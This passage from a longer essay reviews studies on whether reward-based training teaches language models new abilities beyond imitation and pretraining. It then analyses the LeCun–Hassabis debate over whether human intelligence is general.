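R1-Zero doesn't show whether imitation would have worked as well as reward. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared training by imitation with training by reward on tasks whose rules changed after training. In one task, the model had to combine the values of four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other, the model followed directions through city streets, giving its moves as compass directions in training and as "left" or "right" in the test. The instructions always stated the current rule.

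The researchers gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model from Meta, some imitation training, then continued with either reward or more imitation, using the same amount of computation for both. Some versions of the tasks used images and others used written descriptions. They also tested the model on cards of another colour and on streets in other cities.

| What changed in the test | Before | After reward | After imitation |
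| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Card values, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card values, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Type of direction, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Type of direction, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Colour of the cards | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| City | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

Training on reward improved every score, while training on imitation lowered them all. But the reward-trained model still solved only 15% of hands under the new card values, so the paper's title overstates this part of the results. The result for new cities is much stronger.

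The reward can't fully explain the difference. In training, the model earned the same reward whether it followed the rule "a king is worth 10" or "a king is worth whatever the instructions say", just as "go right" and "go to the coin" earned the same reward in CoinRun. The model could probably follow such instructions to some extent before this training. Reward training works on answers the model already tends to give, so it may have damaged that ability less than imitation did.

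The amount of imitation before reward training also mattered. Without any, every attempt at reward training on the card game failed, because the model rambled and the checker couldn't find an answer to reward. After too much, reward couldn't restore the model's performance under the new rule. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes narrowing the gap between reward and imitation by filtering the examples used for imitation. If that works, part of reward's advantage comes from the examples a model trains on, and filtered examples could give imitation the same benefit.

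### One try or many

A better score on the first try could mean that a model has gained new abilities or that it uses its old ones more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to tell these apart by giving models many tries at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its chance of solving it at least once in k tries is

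1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Here is how a model could get better on one try and worse on 256, with invented numbers for two problems:

| | Before reward training | After reward training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problem A, one try | 10% | 80% |
| Problem B, one try | 2% | 0% |
| Average, one try | 6% | 40% |
| Average, 256 tries | 99.7% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found that reward-trained models did better with one try in mathematics, programming and questions about images, but the base models (the same models before reward training) overtook them as the number of tries grew. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its reward-trained version when both had 128 tries per problem.

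With so many tries, a model might reach the right numerical answer by luck. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. In one set, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems. The pattern was the same in programming, where a model is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. A model trained on the answers of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, rather than on reward, solved more problems than its base model at every number of tries.

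Whether an ability was "already there" depends on how many tries the model gets. Yue and colleagues point out that even random typing would eventually produce a correct proof, so they limited their tests to a practical number of tries. But a solution that turns up once in 256 tries is of little use to someone who can't recognise it, and going from 6% to 40% on the first try is a real gain in what a model can achieve. The claim that reward is sufficient, though, depends on where the solutions came from, and in these experiments most of them seem to have come from pretraining.

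Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, offers a mathematical explanation of the trade-off. ("RLVR" is reinforcement learning with verifiable, or checkable, rewards.) In his model, a language model has a fixed list of strategies and picks among them with certain probabilities. Training changes those probabilities according to

new weight of a strategy ∝ old weight × exp(τ × average success of the strategy)

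where τ measures the amount of training. For example, suppose three-quarters of problems yield only to algebra and the rest only to drawing a diagram. A model that picks each strategy half the time solves 50% of problems on one try. If training raises the share of algebra to 90%, the model solves 70% on one try, but its success on the diagram problems falls from 50% to 10%. With ten tries, the untrained model solves 99.9% of all problems and the trained one only 91%.

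Liu proves that if each strategy is the only one that works on some problems, any gain on the first try must reduce success somewhere. He concludes that reward "cannot widen the reasoning frontier". This is almost true by definition in his model, because the list of strategies is fixed and training can only change how often each one is used. His model also assumes that the strategy is chosen without regard to the problem, whereas a real language model can learn to use a diagram when the question calls for one. Liu also proves that the loss disappears if each problem has its own strategy probabilities. So the theorem explains how Yue and colleagues' result could arise, but it doesn't show that reward can never add a strategy.

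### Five new questions

A model might learn more from reward when it searches for information than when it solves mathematics problems. To find the nationality of a film's director, it first has to find out who directed the film, and repeating that search won't give the nationality. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, gave a model with 7 billion parameters a search tool and trained it on 200 questions, rewarding correct answers. They then gave it 64 tries at each of 100 new questions, with up to five searches per try. These questions required one search to build on another.

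The base model solved 77 of these at least once. The reward-trained model solved 81, including five that the base model never solved, but it failed one that the base model had solved. The researchers conclude that training on reward extended what the model could do, contrary to the results for mathematics.

Those numbers are too small to support that conclusion. A model with a 1% chance of success on each try fails all 64 tries about 53% of the time, so the base model may only have been unlucky on some of the "newly solvable" questions. On the mathematics test, which was unrelated to the training, the reward-trained model gained three problems and lost three. The comparison with imitation is more convincing. A model trained to imitate expert searches on the same 200 training questions solved only 73 of the 100. The reward-trained model could solve nine questions that the imitation-trained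 model could not, while the reverse was true of only one.

Other work also finds that reward mostly improves access to what a model already has. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) tested recall of facts and found that reward-trained models had a large advantage over their base models with up to 64 tries. The gap narrowed as the number of tries approached 256, so the base models often knew the facts but rarely produced them. By contrast, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reward can take a model beyond what its base model can do when the training tasks come in a planned order, called a curriculum.

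### Rewards at random

A model's score can rise even when its reward contains no information about which answers are right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which random rewards raised the score of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on the MATH-500 mathematics test, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Random rewards did little for the Llama and OLMo2 model families, and sometimes made them worse.

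One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of them, while a Llama model could complete 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that only correct rewards gave consistent gains on new problems the model could not have memorised. Another explanation is that limiting the size of each training update favours whatever the model already tends to do. For this model, that included reasoning in the style of computer code. Researchers still disagree about how much each explanation accounts for.

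Either way, random reward can't have taught the model mathematics, so most of its 21.4-point gain must have come from its prior. A gain after reward training is therefore good evidence of learning from reward only if the model hasn't seen the test before and a meaningless reward doesn't produce the same gain. This matters for research on games because much of it uses Qwen3 models, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) finds signs that Qwen3-8B also memorised test problems.

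### From noughts and crosses to algebra

According to the pebble-collector argument, reward for one thing should produce ability at others. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested something similar. They had language models play noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game against themselves, with a reward that depended only on who won. They then measured how well the models did in mathematics, science and general knowledge.

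Training with reward on several games raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score over eight tests from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training with reward on poker alone raised it to 43.4%, while imitating 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised it only to 39.7%. Liu and colleagues found habits in the model's written reasoning that are useful in both games and mathematics, such as working through cases one by one and calculating expected values.

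Nobody rewarded the model for mathematics, so this result is evidence that reward can have effects beyond its target. But the model had already learned a lot of mathematics in pretraining, and the games may mainly have taught it to use that knowledge more carefully. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained further after pretraining, gained only 2.0 points.

*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added 26 games written by a language model to the original three, and measured the gain from imitation and then from reward. A small model first imitated a larger one playing these games, then played against itself for reward. Over 13 tests, imitation raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 45.5% to 62.5%, and reward added another 2.4 points. For the other three models, reward added between 0.3 and 2.8 points.

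When Li and colleagues removed the larger model's written reasoning from the examples and kept its moves, the small model's score dropped to 28.8%, far below where it had started. So the benefit came from the reasoning, which the larger model had learned before it saw these games.

Variety helped here, as it did in CoinRun and XLand. The small model averaged 59.1% after imitating recorded games from four families, and 63.5% after imitating the same number of recorded games from 23 families. *Stratagem* (2026) similarly reports that training on several games gave the best results on six of nine tests.

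A language model can also invent its own problems. In Zhao, Wu and colleagues' *Absolute Zero* (2025), a model writes short programming exercises, such as predicting what a program will output, and then tries to solve them. A computer runs the programs to check the answers. The model also earns a reward for inventing an exercise, equal to 1 minus the share of its attempts that succeed, or 0 if all succeed or all fail. If it solves an exercise in one of eight attempts, the reward for inventing it is 0.875. This reward steers training towards tasks at the edge of the model's ability, as the software that chose tasks in XLand did for its agents.

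Training on these exercises raised the mathematics scores of two models by 10.9 and 15.2 points. Specialist programming models that had trained on human-written problems gained only 0.65 points in mathematics on average. This is good evidence that the choice of tasks affects how far learning carries over. But the models had already learned from human text, so the "zero data" in the paper's subtitle describes only the second stage of training. Larger models gained more, with increases of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion.

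### Animals and ghosts

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, accept that human data has given language models a "sweeping level of generality". They expect the next advances to come from agents that learn mostly from their own experience, because imitating people can't take a machine far beyond what people know. They made a similar point earlier in "Reward is enough", writing that recordings of squirrels gathering nuts would be unlikely to teach an agent to build a nut-harvesting machine.

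"Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025) proposes agents that keep learning over months or years and get their rewards from the world. A health assistant, for example, might earn reward when its user's resting heart rate improves, rather than when someone approves of its advice. This would let an agent discover good advice that no expert would have recognised beforehand. It would also make learning slow, since a heart rate takes weeks to change and many other things affect it.

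Sutton is more critical of language models than the essay is. In slides on the Deep RL Course website, he sums up his view of knowledge as "to know is to predict experience". On the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2025, he argued that language models predict what a person would say, not what will happen, and that they have no goal in the outside world against which to check whether they were right. This describes pretraining fairly but fits R1-Zero less well, because that model learned from whether its attempts worked, at least during training.

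Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, replied in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) that animals don't learn everything from experience either. A newborn zebra can soon run after its mother, so evolution must have supplied most of what it needs. Engineers can't rerun evolution, and Karpathy regards pretraining on human text as a crude but practical substitute. He thinks this produces a different kind of mind from an animal's, and he compares it to a ghost because it is distilled from what people have written. He agrees with Sutton that AI researchers may still have something to learn from animals.

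In his reply, Karpathy justifies pretraining but gives up the idea that reward alone is enough. If the zebra and the language model both need a rich prior before reward can teach them much, they differ mainly in where that prior came from. Sutton could answer that a prior made from human text will eventually limit an agent. Researchers could test this by giving agents with and without pretraining the same long experience and checking whether the agents without pretraining eventually overtake the others.

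Silver has since left DeepMind to pursue learning from experience. According to *Era of Experience* (2026), he founded the company Ineffable Intelligence, which reportedly raised about a billion dollars in its first funding round. The funding reflects investors' expectations and doesn't show what the method can do. He also worked on DiscoRL, the system that discovered a competitive learning rule from agents' experience in games.

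### Hard problems and easy questions

The best models of late 2026 combine pretraining and reinforcement learning so thoroughly that their scores reveal little about what either contributes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together. Astra is clearly not a specialist in one narrow task, since it mastered the ARC-AGI-3 games and also scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems.

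Language models still give inconsistent answers to questions that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions, in groups of four similar ones. The models could solve nearly all of them when given several tries. But a model that was right once could be wrong when the researchers repeated the question or changed it slightly.

Even a very accurate model would show some inconsistency of this kind. If its mistakes were independent, a model that answered 97% of questions correctly would get all four questions in a group right 89% of the time, and would do so twice in a row only 78% of the time.

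The real inconsistency was mainly in basic visual perception, where letting the models reason for longer helped only a little. Reward can still improve perception. In the card game, Chu and colleagues found that training on reward made the model better at recognising the cards, even though the reward depended only on its final answer.

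## The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis over whether humans are general at all

In December 2025, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued in public about whether humans have general intelligence. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was about to leave Meta, said on the podcast The Information Bottleneck (*EP20*, 2025) that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". Hassabis, co-founder and chief executive of Google DeepMind, answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect".

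The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports both sides of the dispute. LeCun said that people use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence, which he considers very specialised. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (2025) quotes him explaining that we don't notice this because we are general in all the problems we can imagine, but there are many we can't imagine. He had already said in a Paris talk, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, that Meta disliked the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) because human intelligence is specialised.

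Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it learns from, as the no-free-lunch theorem suggests. But he argued that the brain's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Elon Musk sided with him.

In his reply on X, LeCun agreed that a trained person with unlimited pens and paper could compute anything a computer can. But he objected that this person would be hopelessly inefficient at most problems, and he offered a calculation of how few problems a brain can handle.

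### Counting functions

Suppose you look at pictures made of n dots, each black or white, and answer a yes-or-no question about each picture, such as whether it shows a cat. There are 2ⁿ possible pictures. A function, in LeCun's sense, is one complete set of yes-or-no answers for all of them, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) functions. Two dots give four pictures and 16 functions, while three dots give eight pictures and 256 functions.

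The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, it can carry 2^1,000,000 different signals, a number with 301,030 digits, and there are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways of answering yes or no to them all. LeCun then puts a limit on the brain. It has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, and he allows 32 bits to describe each one:

10¹⁴ × 32 = 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits

That many bits can describe at most 2^(3.2×10¹⁵) different brains, so brains of this size can represent at most that many functions, a vanishingly small share of all the functions. LeCun concluded that humans are absurdly specialised.

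His arithmetic is right, and it holds for far fewer than a million fibres. The number of functions exceeds the brain's limit at 52 dots, because 2⁵² is about 4.5 × 10¹⁵. Most ways of sorting 8 × 8 grids of black and white squares are therefore beyond any human brain.

But the same arithmetic applies to every finite machine. A machine with B bits of memory can represent at most 2^B functions, so it would need 2^1,000,000 bits to be able to represent all the functions LeCun counts, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. By this standard nothing anyone could build would be general, so the count doesn't show that humans in particular are specialised. It supports the specialisation claim only in the trivial sense that there are conceivable problems we couldn't solve.

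Counting functions doesn't show whether a human is more general than an octopus either. The share of all the functions that either can represent is practically zero, and the raw number depends only on storage capacity. The human brain's 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits come to 400 terabytes, so by raw number, 21 hard disks of 20 terabytes each, filled with random answers, would count as less specialised than a person.

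Almost all of the functions that a brain can't represent have no pattern, so no learner could predict the answers it hadn't seen. Failing to learn these functions therefore doesn't show a specifically human limitation. LeCun comes close to this point in *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, when he says that any measure of complexity will classify all but a tiny number of simple things as random.

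### A scrambled optic nerve

To show that humans are specialised in a more interesting sense, LeCun needs a problem with a pattern that people can't learn but some other learner can. He described one years earlier in *Yann LeCun*, an AI Podcast interview. Suppose someone cuts a baby's optic nerve and reconnects its fibres in a random order that stays fixed for life. All the signals still reach the brain, but those from neighbouring points in the scene now arrive at distant places in the visual cortex, where neurons connect mainly to others nearby. LeCun says the child would never learn to see as well as other people.

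This prediction could be false, and it distinguishes humans from other learners. A neural network whose first layer connects every input to every neuron does equally well on scrambled and unscrambled pictures, because it assumes nothing about which points are neighbours, but it usually needs more examples to learn from ordinary pictures. If LeCun is right about the child, the visual cortex learns quickly in a world where neighbouring points tend to belong to the same object, and badly in one where they don't.

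Nobody has scrambled a baby's optic nerve, but in 2000 von Melchner, Pallas and Sur reported a milder experiment on newborn ferrets. They made nerve fibres from the eye grow into the pathway that normally carries sound. The ferrets still responded to lights as things they saw, though their vision through this pathway was less sharp. The result suggests that the cortex is less tied to one job than its usual wiring implies, but it doesn't test LeCun's prediction, because the fibres kept some of their spatial order.

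Even if the child couldn't learn to see, the specialisation would be very broad. Neighbouring points belong together in forests, in aircraft cockpits and on the surface of the Moon, so a learner that relies on this will cope almost anywhere in the physical world.

LeCun also suggests that nature may contain patterns that people are not equipped to notice. We describe a gas by a few numbers, such as its pressure and temperature, and treat the motion of its individual molecules as heat. He thinks their motion may have a strong structure that we can't perceive. But this possibility counts as evidence of a human limitation only once some other learner finds the structure.

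### Enough time and paper

Hassabis bases his case on the Turing machine, an imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to a fixed table of rules. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can run any program. Hassabis calls the human brain and large AI models "approximate Turing Machines".

This standard is easy to meet, whereas LeCun's is hard. Rule 110, for example, is a system made up of an endless row of cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every step, a cell becomes 0 if it and its right-hand neighbour are both 0, or if it and both its neighbours are 1. Otherwise it becomes 1. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 can carry out any computation if somebody sets up the right starting pattern. By this standard, then, a row of cells is as general as a person, given unlimited time and memory.

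Being able to compute anything is also different from being able to learn anything. Rule 110 learns nothing unless its starting pattern contains a learning program. A universal computer can run a good learning program or a bad one, so being universal doesn't give the brain useful priors or a good way to learn from experience.

The standard also ignores time. The chess computer Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions per second. A person doing the same calculations by hand, at one position per second, would need more than 1,100 years for a move that took Deep Blue three minutes. LeCun is right that a useful definition of general intelligence has to include limits on time and memory.

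Hassabis does identify one real difference between species, however. People can follow written instructions for a procedure they have never seen, and no other animal is known to do this. This ability lets people use long division, or the rule for finding long routes between dots, without having evolved a special ability for either. LeCun's count doesn't measure this advantage over an octopus, because it includes only how much a brain can store.

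### Is Magnus Carlsen any good at chess?

LeCun's favourite example of a human weakness is chess. He told Manyika that if people had general intelligence, you couldn't buy a $30 gadget that beats you at chess. On the podcast, he blamed our small memories, which can't hold the branching tree of possible moves. Hassabis replied that it is amazing that humans, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, could invent chess, as well as science and Boeing 747s.

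In February 2026, LeCun and three co-authors set out his side of the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, because it isn't particularly difficult to write a program that plays much better.

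But losing to a specialist doesn't make someone a specialist. The $30 gadget can't cook, drive or explain the rules of chess. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves argue that specialists tend to beat generalists, because the resources a generalist uses for one task aren't available for others. They cite biologists who say that a generalist organism has traits suited to various environments, but never the ideal combination for any one of them. On this account, we should expect a generalist to lose to a chess machine.

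Hassabis's examples have a different weakness. They show what a civilisation can do, since no single person invented science or could build a 747 alone. Goldfeder and colleagues separate two things people mean when they call humans general. One is that an ordinary educated adult can do many things, such as plan, move around and think abstractly. The other is that people can specialise in almost anything, so that one becomes a plumber and another a mathematician. The second requires only that the same child could have learned any of many different trades, so it can be true even if nobody can build a 747 alone.

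### The tasks we evolved to address

Goldfeder and colleagues think that both of these ideas are circular, because they define generality in human terms and then treat humans as the model of it. This criticism is fair for some definitions. They quote Hassabis describing AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". Humans meet that description automatically, so meeting it can't show that they are general. But the criticism doesn't apply to a definition such as "able to achieve many different goals in many different settings", which humans might have failed to meet.

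The paper also rejects broader definitions of this kind. It argues that no system with finite resources could satisfy a definition that covers every computable task, and that a definition covering only some tasks isn't really about generality. It therefore calls Chollet's description of human intelligence as general "in a limited sense" a contradiction.

This argument works only if "general" means "universal". A general practitioner, for example, doesn't treat every disease. Goldfeder and colleagues deny that they confuse the two terms. They say, correctly, that humans have neither universal intelligence nor the ability to adapt to any computable task, but people who call humans general usually mean something much weaker than either.

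The paper claims that humans are extremely good at adapting "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address", but nobody can test this until that range is stated. The claim is false if the range contains only the problems our ancestors faced, such as finding food and judging other people, because people have also learned to prove theorems and fly aircraft. If the range is widened to whatever an evolved human brain can learn, the claim can't be false, because the range is then defined by what humans can do. The paper criticises other people's definitions for the same mistake.

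One could repair the claim by listing abilities instead of tasks. Flying an aircraft draws on sight, control of the hands and a feel for how objects move, all useful to our ancestors. Algebra may draw on language and a sense of small numbers. The claim would then predict that people do badly wherever none of these abilities helps, as they might with scrambled vision or four-dimensional shapes. This version is worth testing, but a set of abilities that can combine to produce both algebra and aviation is already very general.

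Goldfeder and colleagues give echolocation as another example of something humans can't do at a high level. Some blind people learn to locate objects by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, though far less well than bats. Because people can partly adapt to the task, it is hard to classify as simply inside or outside the human range.

LeCun and Hassabis both say that evolution shaped the brain for survival. LeCun infers that human intelligence must be specialised, while Hassabis is impressed that it can do so much more than survival required. Neither inference follows from the brain's origin alone. We have to look at what people can learn and how their minds learn it.

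### Beer and playing cards

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether the mind consists of many specialised programs or a few general ones. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who helped found evolutionary psychology, argue that it consists of many specialised programs, each evolved to solve a particular problem.

Their best-known evidence uses a puzzle with four cards. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides are D, F, 3 and 7. The task is to work out which cards you have to turn over to check the rule "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other". The answer is D and 7, because only a D paired with something other than 3 would break the rule. Usually fewer than a quarter of people get this right.

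Now suppose the cards describe people in a bar, with a drink on one side and an age on the other. The visible sides are beer, cola, 25 and 16, and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18. Most people correctly choose beer and 16, although the logic is the same as in the first version. Cosmides and Tooby attribute the difference to a specialised mental program for catching cheats. Others think the second version makes it clearer what would break the rule. Either way, people can learn the logic of the first version once someone explains it. The effect of content on how easily people reason is therefore some evidence for specialised mechanisms, but it does not show that people are unable to reason about unfamiliar content.

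The psychologist Steven Pinker takes a similar view to Cosmides and Tooby. In *So how does the mind work?*, he lists specialisation as a major theme of his work, by which he means that the mind has distinct faculties rather than a single general-purpose learning device. Sperber (2001), in *In defense of massive modularity*, defends what he calls an "extremist" version of this view, but he also asks how large the specialised domains are. They range from a fear of snakes, which covers very little, to naive physics, our everyday understanding of how objects behave, which covers most of what we can see and touch.

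The size of the domains matters a great deal, because a mind made of specialised faculties as broad as naive physics could still be general in what it achieved. Similarly, a computer's processor consists of specialised circuits but can run any program that fits in memory. Even if human intelligence is a collection of specialised capabilities, as Goldfeder and colleagues describe it, we would still not know how wide a range of tasks the collection can handle.

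Buller and Hardcastle agree that the adult brain is at least partly divided into specialised modules, but they argue that these form during development, as the brain reorganises itself in response to what a person has to do. Literate adults, for example, have a patch of visual cortex that responds strongly to written words. Natural selection can't have built that patch for reading, because writing is only about 5,000 years old and few people could read until recently. Learning must have adapted a part of the brain that had other uses.

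The opposite mistake is possible too. *Duplications and domain generality* argues that what looks like one general mechanism may be several copies of a specialised one. If people used a single mechanism to find patterns in both speech and pictures, for example, those who were good at one should tend to be good at the other, and doing both at once should be hard. The paper reports that abilities of this kind are only weakly related across domains, that several domains can use the same computation at once, and that the computation works in many domains but not in others. The last finding is better evidence for specialisation than LeCun's count, because it concerns patterns that people can find in one kind of material and not in another.

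Chiappe and MacDonald (2005) argue in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning* that evolution favoured general mechanisms directly, because our ancestors often faced new problems. Natural selection can build a specialised program only for a recurring problem, so new problems would have favoured mechanisms such as working memory, which holds information in mind for any task.

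Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) apply a similar idea to the differences between humans and other animals in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*. They argue that an overall increase in how much information the brain can process explains these differences better than a series of separate new abilities. More capacity can make new kinds of problems solvable, as a slightly longer memory did for Legg and Hutter's simple agent.

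If one increase in capacity set humans apart from other species by improving memory, language and mathematics together, as Cantlon and Piantadosi propose, evolution didn't have to prepare us for each of them separately. Their explanation is compatible with Cosmides and Tooby's view that people reason more easily about some things than others, since a brain with more capacity can still have strong priors. So human minds probably contain both specialised and general mechanisms, and researchers disagree mainly about the proportions.

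### How fast, and at what?

Goldfeder and colleagues want AI researchers to pursue superhuman adaptable intelligence instead of AGI. A system has it if it can adapt to outperform humans at any task they can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks they can't do. They propose measuring progress by how quickly a system learns new tasks, because no one could test every possible skill.

Measuring speed of learning is sensible, and it avoids an argument over the word "general". But unlike Chollet's formula, this measure doesn't account for what the learner already knew, so a robot that had spent years folding shirts would get full credit for quickly learning to fold towels. The proposal also depends on which tasks count as useful, and the paper does not define "utility".

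The choice of tasks can reverse the result. Here are three learners, with invented numbers for the hours each needs to reach a set standard:

| Learner | Chess | Laundry | Average, equal weights | Average, chess weighted 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 200 | 101 | 11.9 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| C | 30 | 300 | 165 | 43.5 |

B is the fastest learner if the two tasks count equally, and A is the fastest if chess matters much more. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) that this problem affects every attempt to put intelligence on a single scale. Like Legg and Hutter, they define general intelligence by the range of goals and environments an agent can handle. But the possible goals and environments are vast in number, and there is no correct way to divide them up and weight them. They say that for any plausible formula, another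 equally plausible one gives a very different score.

They apply this to humans too. Nearly all of a person's plans will fail in interstellar space, deep under the sea or inside the Earth's crust. People also can't detect electrical fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. Some of these limits are more physical than mental, and people have travelled to the deep sea in vehicles they designed. But the examples are a useful reminder that we usually judge generality by tasks we happen to care about.

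Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that some comparisons are meaningful. They say that chess machines are narrower than humans by almost any plausible measure. In the table, A learns both tasks faster than C, so A ranks above C however one weights the tasks. The comparison between people and chess machines is nearly as clear, but comparing people with the best AI models is more like comparing A with B. In the earlier interview, LeCun started to say that humans are "only slightly more general than" something else before the interviewer interrupted him, and that phrase makes sense only if generality comes in degrees.

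Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from ours. An image classifier may identify most objects reliably and still mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle, which no person would do. They argue that one ridiculous mistake doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't show that people lack it. By the same reasoning, Carlsen's losses to a computer show a weakness in human thinking, but not how many other things people can learn.

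### What LeCun and Hassabis disagree about

Much of the dispute is about the word "general". LeCun tells Manyika, "it's the word general that I just don't agree with." In the same conversation, he says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, which is very close to what Hassabis means by AGI. If both called such a machine "human-level AI", as LeCun suggests, neither would have to change his predictions about what it could do.

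Experiments could settle other parts of the dispute, such as how badly people learn when a familiar kind of structure is missing. Researchers can't rewire a baby's eyes, but they could give adults and machines the same picture puzzles in normal and scrambled versions, with the pixels of every scrambled picture rearranged in the same way, and count how many examples each needs. If people did far worse on the scrambled puzzles and some machines did equally well on both, that would be good evidence for LeCun's claim about the visual system.

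Another factual question is how much a system loses by being broad. Goldfeder and colleagues want separate AI systems for predicting protein shapes and folding laundry, because they expect a system that does both to be worse at each than a specialist. They cite AlphaFold, which greatly improved predictions of protein shapes by concentrating on that one problem. Experiments with other systems have had mixed results. SIMA 2 lost some of its ability in mathematics and science when it trained on video games, while the models in SPIRAL became better at mathematics by playing simple games.

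However, Goldfeder and colleagues allow an exception that makes their prediction hard to test. They say a broad system might match the specialists if it "internally recovers specialization", for example by sending each task to a different part of its network. A system that predicted protein structures and folded laundry as well as any specialist could then be counted as internally specialised, rather than as evidence against the prediction. To make the prediction testable, they would have to say beforehand how much the parts can share and still count as specialised. Researchers could then compare a single system with two separate ones that had the same total computing power and data.

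LeCun and DeepMind's researchers also disagree about how to reach human-level AI, and how soon. LeCun said on the podcast that training language models on more data, with new variations on reinforcement learning, was "just never going to work" as a path to superintelligence. He wants systems that learn a model of the physical world and use it to plan. Shane Legg, another co-founder of DeepMind, said the same month that AI agents could do many human cognitive tasks by 2028.

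LeCun's prediction is about more than vocabulary, and some later evidence counts against his reasons for it. He told Manyika that a language model has to be trained for all the situations it may encounter. GPT-6 Astra has since learned the unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer actions than most people needed. Those games have fixed rules and clear goals, though, so they don't test his claim that language models understand too little about the physical world. A robot that had to learn to fold laundry in an unfamiliar home would be a better test.
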